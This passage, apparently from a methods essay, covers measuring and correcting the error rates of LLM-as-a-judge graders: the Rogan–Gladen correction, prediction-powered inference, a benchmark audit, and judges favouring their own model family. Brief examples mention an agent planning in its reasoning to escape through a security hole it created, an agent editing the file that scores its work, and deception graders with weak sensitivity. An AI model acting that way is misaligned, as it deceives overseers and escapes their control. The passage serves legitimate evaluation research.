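All of this assumes that the labels are right. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical example from *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards* (Valenstein, 1990). In that example, a medical test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have one of 67.1% when judged against an imperfect standard.

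When positives are rare, a few wrong labels can make a grader's measured sensitivity far too low. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. A labeller finds all 50 but also marks 24 of the 950 honest transcripts as deceptive, an error rate of 2.5%. The grader flags 49 of the 50 and correctly passes the 24. Those 24 count as misses, so the grader's measured sensitivity is 49 out of 74, or 66%, instead of 98%. At a base rate of 0.5%, a labeller who wrongly marked just 0.5% of honest transcripts as deceptive would make a perfect grader appear to miss about half the deception.

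Wrong labels can also make a grader look too good. Suppose 20 of the 50 deceptive transcripts are so subtle that both the labeller and the grader miss them, and the grader flags the other 30. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity is 60%. This is a particular risk when an evaluator saves money by taking reference labels from a second language model, which may make the same mistakes as the grader. Some statistical methods estimate error rates without trusted labels, but many assume that the labeller's and grader's mistakes are independent, which Hawkins and colleagues consider highly questionable in most cases.

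Hawkins and colleagues show that having an expert re-check only the cases on which the grader and the labeller disagree always raises the measured sensitivity and specificity, sometimes above their true values. This happens because the expert never sees the mistakes that the grader and labeller share. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that the expert also check a random sample of the cases on which the two agree.

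Their worked example has 3,000 cases and an apparent sensitivity of 90%. An infallible expert checks 200 cases from each of the four combinations of verdict and label. Scaling the results up to all 3,000 cases gives a sensitivity of 95.6%. Correcting only the disagreements would have given 98.6%, 3 points too high. A simple random sample would need about 1,450 cases to match the precision of the 800 the expert checks.

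Real experts are fallible, and a grader's estimated error rates can depend heavily on how fallible the evaluator assumes the experts are. In *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, Omurtag and Fenton (2012) estimated how accurate emergency patients' brain-wave recordings were when epilepsy specialists read them without the patient's details or the technician's notes. The reference was a set of readings made with full information. The specialists agreed with each other only moderately. After allowing for this disagreement, Omurtag and Fenton estimated a specificity of 64% if the reference was otherwise perfect. With the same data, the estimate rose to 81% if the reference missed 10% of abnormal cases and wrongly flagged 2% of normal ones.

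### Experts, non-experts and autograders

Expert labels are expensive, so it matters whether non-experts can grade well enough to replace them. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, compared language models and non-experts with expert graders. The models gave numerical scores to school essays, biology answers, responses to harmful requests and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Of five ways to prompt the models, the simplest, a single prompt containing the instructions and the rubric, generally worked best.

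The non-experts graded only the essays and the biology answers. Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale.

| | Essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error, GPT-4.1 with the simple prompt | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| Error, non-experts | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| Cost and time, GPT-4.1 | $0.19, 10 seconds | $0.16, 16 seconds |
| Cost and time, one non-expert | $300, 5 hours | $240, 4 hours |

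The costs are for 47 essays and 48 biology answers. At these costs, the model is about 1,500 times cheaper than people, or at least 400 times cheaper if the evaluator pays them the rates of an online crowd-work platform.

The non-experts would have been a poor source of reference labels, since they were no closer to the experts than the model was. But only three people graded each set. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage was 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 on biology, where it was not statistically significant.

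The cost comparison also leaves out the experts' scores, which were needed to measure the model's accuracy. Even at the non-experts' rate of $5 to $6 a case, a calibration set of 400 labels would cost at least $2,000.

These error figures can't replace sensitivity and specificity. An average error of 10% could mean a small error on every response or a complete mistake on one in ten. A useless grader can also have an average error that seems acceptable. On the DNA records, one automated method of improving the prompt left four models with exactly the same error, 18.8%. The most likely explanation is that they all gave the same scores, perhaps a single score for every record. A grader that gave every record the same score would provide no information, yet its error would be almost identical to that of the non-experts on biology.

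### When careful labellers disagree

Even an expert can't reliably label some properties, such as "intentional misalignment", where an agent knowingly acts against the rules its developer set. Suppose an agent writing code for a company passes a user's input to a database without checking it, creating a security hole. If the agent writes in its reasoning that it plans to escape through the hole, almost anyone would call this intentional. Without that statement, the same code could be an honest mistake. Labellers would probably disagree, and adding more of them wouldn't help because the transcript doesn't contain the answer.

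This also makes it hard to find out what a grader misses. The easiest way to get a misaligned transcript past the grader is to remove the agent's stated intention, but that also removes the labeller's reason for calling it misaligned. A search for transcripts that fool the grader therefore produces many ambiguous cases and few clear misses.

One solution is to define the label by what the agent does. People can usually agree on whether an agent edited the file that scores its work, and METR's definition of cheating is largely based on actions like this. The evaluator gets more reliable labels but no longer measures intention.

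Evaluators can also let labellers answer "unclear" and report how much the grader's measured error rates depend on those cases. Suppose a grader flags 38 of 40 clear positives and 8 of 20 unclear cases. Its sensitivity is 95% on the clear positives, but on the whole set it could be anywhere from 73% to 96%, depending on which unclear cases are really positive. Labelling more transcripts of the same kind would not narrow that range.

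### When an evaluator needs fresh labels

A grader's error rates can change with the model it grades. When Mistral Large graded biology answers from two small models, Fiedler found that its J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.13 to 0.46. The subject also made a large difference. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.64 in maths and 0.18 in biology when it graded answers from Gemma 3 12B.

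The work an evaluator has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | Old human labels | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model under test | May not represent its outputs | Label a sample of the new model's outputs |
| New tasks or subject | May not represent the new cases | Label a sample of the new cases |
| Rubric redefines a positive | Answer a different question | Relabel the outputs and rerun the grader with the new rubric |
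| New judge version, or a prompt reworded without changing the definition | Still valid | Run the new judge on the old labelled outputs |

Replacing a judge therefore takes little extra work, and Fiedler notes that guides for practitioners already recommend running the new judge on the same labelled set. But an evaluator who keeps rewording the prompt until the judge agrees with those labels will need new labelled examples to measure its accuracy.

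Fiedler suggests reusing error rates across models only after labels from each model have shown that the rates are stable, which gives up part of the labelling that reuse would save. A small check can miss a substantial difference. With 100 positives and 100 negatives from each of two models, and a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the difference in J has a margin of about ±0.12. Mistral Large's J in maths differed by 0.12 between Fiedler's two models, and the interval was compatible with anything from no difference to a J that is 0.25 lower for one model than for the other.

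## Correcting a score and stating its uncertainty

An evaluator who has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the apparent rate the other way round, starting from the score and working back to the true rate:

corrected rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

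The numerator subtracts the positives that the grader would report even if there were no true cases. Dividing by J then undoes the compression. In the deception example, subtracting the 2% false positive rate from the apparent rate of 2.44% leaves 0.44%, and dividing that by a J of 0.88 gives the true rate of 0.5%.

The rest of this section mostly uses the earlier judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. Suppose it marks 620 of 1,000 answers as correct. Subtracting the false positive rate of 30% from 62% leaves 32%, and dividing by 0.6 gives a corrected accuracy of 53%.

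### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score is less precise than the raw one, because the evaluator has only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for its variance:

variance = [ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − c)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + c² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / J².

Here, a is the apparent rate, n is the number of graded answers, c is the corrected rate, sp is the specificity and se is the sensitivity. The evaluator measured specificity on m₀ truly wrong answers and sensitivity on m₁ truly right ones.

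The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the raw score. The second comes from the limited number of wrong answers used to measure specificity. Specificity only affects how the judge grades wrong answers, so this term is multiplied by (1 − c)² and nearly disappears when almost every answer is right. The third is the matching term for sensitivity, which is measured on right answers, and it is multiplied by c².

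The variance formula has J² in the denominator because the correction divides any chance error in the raw score by J. If the raw score is one point too high by chance, the corrected score is 1/J points too high, so the variance is multiplied by 1/J². That factor is 2.8 for a judge with a J of 0.6 and 25 for a judge with a J of 0.2.

Suppose the evaluator measured each error rate on 100 labelled answers.

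| Source of error | Term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 graded answers | 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 = 0.000236 | 25% |
| Specificity, 100 labels | 0.467² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.000457 | 48% |
| Sensitivity, 100 labels | 0.533² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.000256 | 27% |
| Sum | 0.000949 | 100% |

Dividing the sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00264, so the standard error is 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the raw score. The 95% interval runs from 43% to 63%. The raw score's interval, 59% to 65%, is much narrower because it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

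Three quarters of the variance comes from the labels, so grading more answers won't help much. Even an unlimited number would only lower the standard error to 4.5 points.

Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of labels, and about two of each to the graded answers. The adjustment barely changes the interval in this example, which becomes 43% to 64%. They simulated this judge at 21 levels of true accuracy, with 1,000 answers and 200 labels each time. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level. At all but a few levels, the raw score's intervals almost never contained it.

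The formula treats the graded cases as independent. When they come in clusters, an evaluator can use a *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data and takes the interval from the spread of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one in a study of peer reviews of 82 scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar, and a check on 164 pairs estimated its sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty from checking only 164 pairs, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. Resampling whole papers matters because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other. The interval still depends on the judge's error rates being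 the same across all 65,704 pairs.

### Splitting the labels between right and wrong answers

An evaluator who can label 200 answers may want to know how to divide the labels between right and wrong answers. Only the last two terms of the variance depend on this split. They have the form A/m₀ + B/m₁, where A = (1 − c)² × sp(1 − sp) and B = c² × se(1 − se).

Moving one label from right answers to wrong ones lowers the first term by about A/m₀² and raises the second by about B/m₁². The best split is where these are equal, since any further move would then cost as much as it gains. That gives

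m₀ / m₁ = √(A/B) = [(1 − c) × √(sp(1 − sp))] / [c × √(se(1 − se))].

For this judge, the numerator is 0.467 × 0.458 = 0.214 and the denominator is 0.533 × 0.3 = 0.160. The split is therefore 43% right answers (86 labels) and 57% wrong answers (114 labels). Lee and colleagues give a simpler rule that assumes both error rates are small, which gives a split of 49% to 51%.

In this case the choice hardly affects the standard error, which is 5.09 points with the best split and 5.13 with an equal one. A random sample of answers, about 53% of them right, would give 5.2.

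An uneven split is more useful when positives are rare. For the deception grader, the formula gives 93 honest transcripts for every deceptive one. A set of 200 would then include only about two deceptive transcripts, too few to show whether the grader can detect deception. Lee and colleagues avoid this by starting with a small pilot, for example 10 cases of each kind, and dividing up only the remaining labels.

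The evaluator also can't select only wrong answers to label, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone labels them. Choosing answers by the judge's verdict doesn't solve this. If the evaluator labels mostly answers that the judge passed, the judge's sensitivity will look too high unless the evaluator reweights the cases.

### When the labels alone do better

If the 200 labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test, the share that people marked correct is itself an estimate of the model's accuracy. Its standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 5.1 points for the corrected score, so the evaluator would have had a more precise estimate without using the judge.

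The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of labelled answers that were right, which is also information about the model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected score is still more precise than an estimate from the labels alone, assuming unlimited graded answers and equal sensitivity and specificity. Unless both are above 85% (a J above 0.71), the corrected score is never more precise, whatever the model's accuracy. When both are 90%, it is more precise if the model's accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

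Many judges are worse than this. Fiedler published error rates for eight combinations of judge, model and subject in maths and biology. With these rates and a random sample of labels, the variance formula shows that the labels alone would have given a more precise estimate in all eight cases.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the labelled answers and uses the judge only to adjust for chance differences between those answers and the rest. Suppose an evaluator has 1,200 answers, picks 200 at random for people to label, and runs the judge on all of them.

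1. People mark 120 of the 200 labelled answers as correct, or 60%. This is the starting estimate.
2. The judge marks 132 of the same 200 as correct, or 66%.
3. The judge marks 62% of the other 1,000 as correct.
4. The judge's score is 4 points lower on the unlabelled answers, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly too many right ones. The evaluator therefore moves the estimate down.

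The size of the move depends on a weight, λ:

estimate = labelled mean + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled cases − judge's score on labelled cases).

The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 60 − 4 = 56%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that makes the variance smallest. With n unlabelled and m labelled cases, that weight is

λ = n/(n + m) × (covariance of label and verdict) / (variance of verdict).

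In the example λ is about 0.53, so the estimate is 58%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 62% | 1.5 points, ignoring the judge's mistakes |
| Rogan–Gladen | 53% | 5.3 points |
| Labels alone | 60% | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 56% | 3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 58% | 2.9 points |

The Rogan–Gladen error is a little higher than before because only 80 of the 200 labelled answers were wrong, which makes the specificity less certain.

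This method doesn't need the judge's error rates. If the judge is too lenient, it is too lenient on both the labelled and the unlabelled answers, and the subtraction cancels the leniency on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge. The estimate stays unbiased when the judge errs more on some kinds of answer than on others, so long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test.

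A bad judge also does less damage, because the best weight approaches zero as J does and the estimate returns to the labelled mean. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, notes that PPI++ is never worse than the labelled mean in the limit of large samples. With few labels, the usual interval is less reliable, and the paper suggests using a bootstrap instead. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the fraction of labels a good judge saves is roughly the square of its correlation with the human verdicts.

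### Chen and colleagues' comparison

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, also at ICML) compares the two approaches when the labelled cases are a random sample of the test. It proves that, in large samples, even the version with λ = 1 has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. It also shows that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no standard method improves on PPI++ with the best weight.

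Their simulations each used 2,000 answers, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

They then used real Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted which response people would prefer, and a tenth of the votes were treated as labelled. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. On average, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which at the upper end excludes almost no values.

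PPI++ clearly wins this comparison, but the judges may have contributed nothing. A tenth of the data is 41 to 49 votes, and the ordinary formula applied to those votes alone would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) similarly found only a marginal gain from PPI++ on another set of human preferences, because the judge's preferences correlated only weakly with people's. The paper also warns that a gain isn't guaranteed with small samples.

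Rogan–Gladen also did much better on older Arena data. When Lee and colleagues applied it to six early chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

### When the labelled answers come from somewhere else

Lee and colleagues answer that their estimator still works when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test. Such differences are common because evaluators keep old calibration sets and often build them with extra errors to study the judge.

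Suppose that, with the same judge, 75% of the calibration answers are correct but only 50% of the test answers are. The judge passes 75% of the calibration answers and 60% of the test answers. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 starts from the labelled mean of 75% and subtracts the 15-point difference between the two pass rates, which gives 60%. Rogan–Gladen gives (60% − 30%) / 0.6 = 50%, the true value.

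Prediction-powered inference fails here because it treats the whole difference between the calibration set and the test as sampling error. In general, its bias is (1 − λJ) times the difference in accuracy between the two. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such shifts, which they leave to future work. The plain-language summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* on the conference site says the approach is "often, though not always" more reliable.

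Lee and colleagues' reply also assumes something, namely that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the test set as on the calibration set. They argue that this is realistic because the evaluator uses the same judge with the same prompt on both. But one set of answers may be harder to grade than the other. If accuracy fell from 75% to 50% because the questions were harder, the wrong answers may also have been harder to spot.

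Suppose specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 on the new questions. The judge now passes 65% of the answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives 58% instead of the true 50%. The correction multiplies an error in specificity by (1 − true rate)/J, so the same error distorts the corrected score more when the judge is worse. Using one calibration set for several models also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which was not true of Fiedler's judges when they graded two models on biology.

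*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to compare two versions of a test, with error rates from a separate audit of 288 cases. The corrected difference had an interval from −15 to +20 points. A larger audit would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have been valid only if the audit's error rates applied to the 300 cases in the comparison.

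Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. This helps if response length changed the judge's behaviour and the evaluator measured it. If people can label a random sample of the new answers, prediction-powered inference avoids the problem altogether.

### Faulty answers in the BIRD benchmark

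The same correction works for auditing a benchmark. In the BIRD benchmark, a model gets a database and a question in plain English, and must write an SQL query that answers the question. The grader runs the model's query and checks whether its result matches that of an official query. If the official query is wrong, the grader may reject a correct answer.

In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) built an automated detector for such faults. Four language models each write their own query for a task. A program then combines several signals, including disagreements between these queries and the official one, and a missing "count" in answer to a "how many" question. A positive is a faulty task.

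The detector flagged 656 of the 1,534 tasks in one version of BIRD's development set, or 42.8%. To measure its error rates, two doctoral students checked a random sample of 200 tasks, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found 68 faulty tasks. The published precision and recall imply that the detector had caught 62 of these and wrongly flagged 15 of the 132 sound ones, so the true positive rate was 0.91 and the false positive rate 0.11. With the unrounded rates,

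(42.8% − 11.4%) / (0.912 − 0.114) = 39%.

The 95% interval is 33% to 45%. Because the 200 tasks were a random sample, the same counts also allow a prediction-powered estimate. The detector flagged 38.5% of the labelled tasks and 43.4% of the others, which suggests the sample was a little cleaner than the rest. Multiplying this difference by the best weight, 0.66, raises the estimate about 3 points above the 34% that the reviewers found.

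| Method | Faulty tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 34% | 27% to 41% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 39% | 33% to 45% |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 37% | 33% to 42% |

The detector has a J of about 0.8, but running it on the whole set and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an interval hardly narrower than the one from the 200 labels alone. Prediction-powered inference makes the interval about a third narrower.

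All three methods support the practical conclusion of *SALUS*, that at least a quarter of this version of BIRD is probably faulty. None of the intervals reflects disagreement about what counts as a fault, though, and that disagreement may matter more than the choice of method. Zhou and colleagues report that earlier audits of BIRD and a similar benchmark found error rates ranging from 7% to over 50%, partly because the audits defined errors differently.

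The paper's headline figure of 37% is for a version of BIRD released in November 2025. The detector flagged 37.2% of that version, and the correction barely changed this figure. At the detector's error rates on that version, false alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate is about 39%, so the raw rate was close to the true rate by luck.

### When correction makes a score worse

Correcting a score removes bias but adds random error. If the bias was small, the corrected score can be further from the truth on average than the raw one, as Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 for disease surveys.

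This happens with the judge in the worked example, whose errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, so the raw score is nearly right around that value. At 70%, the raw score is typically wrong by about 2.5 points and the corrected score, with 100 labels of each kind, by 4.8. The raw score is closer on average for any true accuracy between about 63% and 87%. An evaluator who doesn't already know the true accuracy can't tell whether it falls in that range, so the corrected interval is still safer to rely on, but the raw score is worth publishing too because it may be closer.

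A low J is more serious. When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B on biology, J was 0.09, the true accuracy was 76.6% and the raw score was 69.9%. Fiedler's Rogan–Gladen estimate, using labels from that same model, was 57.5%, with an interval from 0% to 100%, so the correction nearly tripled the error. Prediction-powered inference on the same labels gave 80.6%, with an interval from 75.5% to 85.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by zero when J is zero, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows its use only when the true positive rate is above the false positive rate.

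With few labels, the result can depend on one or two verdicts. In the deception example, suppose the evaluator measured the false positive rate on 100 honest transcripts and treated the 90% sensitivity as known. The apparent rate is 2.44%.

| False alarms among 100 honest transcripts | Corrected rate of deception |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | −0.6% |

The formula gives a negative rate whenever the apparent rate is below the measured false positive rate, and a rate above 100% whenever the apparent rate is above the measured sensitivity. Lee and colleagues cut such results off at 0% or 100%. That is reasonable for a single score if the evaluator also reports the interval, because readers could take "0%" on its own to mean that the behaviour never happens. Averaging many estimates cut off at 0% is riskier, because the cut-off removes negative errors but keeps positive ones, which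 makes the average too high. If an estimate is further below 0% or above 100% than chance can explain, the measured error rates probably don't apply to the cases under test.

The formula can't give a useful correction when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitors AI agents handling customers' transactions and gave a failure rate of 0% on one batch. The paper concludes that nobody can put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. That holds if the judge's sensitivity is unknown. If people have measured it on similar cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 divided by the product of the number of cases and the sensitivity. With 1,000 independent cases and a sensitivity of 20%, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

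The sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* measured a sensitivity of about 20% over patterns of failure, but the judge's reported rate counted individual conversation turns. For batches with some flagged turns, the paper's correction gives a true rate three to six times the reported one. Because the units differ, the paper presents this correction only to illustrate the order of magnitude.

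## Comparing models when the grader treats them differently

Evaluators often only need to know which of two models is better. A grader with the same error rates for both models multiplies the gap between them by J, which shrinks the gap but keeps the order. When the error rates differ, the grader can create a gap between two equally good models or rank the worse model higher.

Suppose models A and B each answer 50% of the questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from either model, but it accepts 30% of A's wrong answers and 20% of B's. Its specificity is therefore 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B.

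| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% | 60% |
| Model B | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 55% |

The whole 5-point gap comes from the judge. B would need a true accuracy of 57% to match A's score. A larger test only makes the false result look more certain. If the answers are independent, a standard significance test would find a difference about 60% of the time with 1,000 questions per model, and almost always with 4,000.

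In general,

reported gap = J for B × true gap + A's accuracy × difference in sensitivity + (1 − A's accuracy) × difference in false positive rate,

where every gap and difference is A's value minus B's. The last two terms disappear if the judge has the same error rates for both models. Otherwise they can easily outweigh the first, especially when the models are close.

### Why a judge's error rates vary

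One reason a grader may treat models differently is that some answers are harder to judge than others, and models differ in how many of these they produce. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge one another's work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judges decided whether each solution passed each hidden test, and running the tests gave the correct answers. The stronger models' failures were more often on problems where the judges made many mistakes. A judge can therefore wrongly pass a larger share of a strong model's failures without preferring that model.

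Judges also seem to be generally lenient on difficult material. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level mathematical proofs, human experts gave an average score of 0.795 out of 1. Llama 4 Maverick gave 0.901, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge closest to the experts, gave 0.830. These averages don't show whether judges were more lenient toward some models' proofs than others, but they could be if some models write more convincing wrong proofs. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that judges marked students' solutions too generously when a solution followed a plausible path or reached the right final answer. In two of its cases, the judge identified the student's main error and still gave too high a mark.

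The judge's confidence may not help an evaluator find such mistakes. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had language models rate how relevant passages were to a search and found that the models were almost always extremely confident, whether or not the passage was relevant.

Style and length may matter too, although the evidence is less direct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the scores judges gave their own responses with trusted reference scores, and identified writing style as one influence on how much judges favoured themselves. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was correlated with output length. Neither result shows how much a judge's sensitivity or specificity would change if a model wrote the same answers at greater length.

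### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour text written by itself or by a model from the same family. This bias is hard to measure because the answers it favours may actually be better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A judge from each family compared pairs of responses to 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own responses, but each saw responses from another model in its family.

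To measure how much a judge favors its own model family, Awuni and colleagues took one family's responses at a time and compared how often different judges chose them. They did this because all the judges tended to rate Qwen's responses highly and Yi's poorly, which distorts the simpler measure of how much more often a judge picks its own family than the other families. By that simpler measure, the Qwen judge had a 16-point preference for Qwen and the Yi judge had none for Yi.

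| Family that wrote the responses | Win rate with its own family's judge | Average win rate with the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges have the same preference for their relatives. The effect hardly changed when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for length, broad similarity of style and the preferences of two human labellers. However, the labellers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, so the adjustment may have missed some differences in quality. Familiarity is one possible explanation. On average, each token of a relative's text was about twice as predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove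 familiarity is the cause.

The judge also chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two responses swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties. This stops a judge's preference for the first response from helping either family, but it also hides any family preference in those pairs.

Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference by dividing how often a judge passes its own failures by how often it passes those of unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, this ratio of false positive rates was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the effect could come from the judges' own failures being on harder problems, so the researchers recalculated the ratio among problems of similar difficulty. On the hardest group, it fell to about 1 for GPT-oss-120B but was still 14 for GPT-5.

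A ratio of 20 may have little effect on a score. GPT-5's verdicts on this benchmark were 97% correct, so it probably passed few failures by unrelated models. If it passed 1% of theirs and 20% of its own, and every model failed 10% of the tests, GPT-5 would gain about 2 points on the others. Its advantage was larger on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, where it gave itself 4 to 5 points more than its general leniency would explain. Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. HealthBench has no objectively correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five other judges as the reference.

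The direction of the preference isn't consistent either. Both Llama judges passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models on LiveCodeBench, but less often on HealthBench. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison as Awuni and colleagues and found that Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. An evaluator whose judge is related to one of the models has good reason to worry, but can't tell from that alone which model will benefit or by how much.

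### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler's study shows how unequal error rates can affect a comparison between two models, and what happens when an evaluator tries to correct it. Fiedler chose Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B because they perform similarly. They answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, including 1,290 in maths and 717 in biology. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the answers. Each judge saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not the letter it chose, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and enough to reach the correct answer.

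The answer key gave Fiedler the truth for every question. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set, as if people had labelled the answers, and the other two thirds were the test. Fiedler then compared several ways of estimating the difference between the models:

- The raw estimate subtracts one judge score from the other.
- Shared calibration measures the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers alone and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to both models. A company might do this if it had labels for its current model and no money to label a challenger's answers.
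- Separate Rogan–Gladen measures the error rates for each model on its own answers, which takes twice as many labels.
- Prediction-powered inference also uses labels from each model. Fiedler tried it with the same total number of labels as shared calibration and with twice as many.

The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
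|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered, same labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
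| Prediction-powered, twice the labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model by 4.8 points, yet both judges put it more than 11 points behind. Fiedler's text draws attention to the judges' low specificity for Gemma, but the difference in sensitivity did most of the damage. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. Putting its error rates into the formula for the reported gap gives

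1.8 (the true gap, shrunk) − 18.5 (sensitivity) + 1.1 (false positives) = −15.6 points,

which is close to the −12.7 that Fiedler observed.

Gemma 4 also marked down Gemma 3, a model from its own family, so family preference can't explain this result. Both judges accepted exactly the same share of Gemma 3's right answers, which suggests that the answers themselves were the cause. When Gemma 3 chose the right letter, its reasoning may more often have been thin or faulty. A judge that rejected such an answer would be following its instructions, but the verdict would count as a mistake under Fiedler's answer key.

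The same judge can also favour different models in different subjects. In engineering, Mistral Large accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's. The raw estimate put Gemma 9.3 points ahead, but its true lead was 1.2 points.

### Why shared calibration made it worse

When both models share one set of error rates, the constant in the Rogan–Gladen formula cancels and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33.

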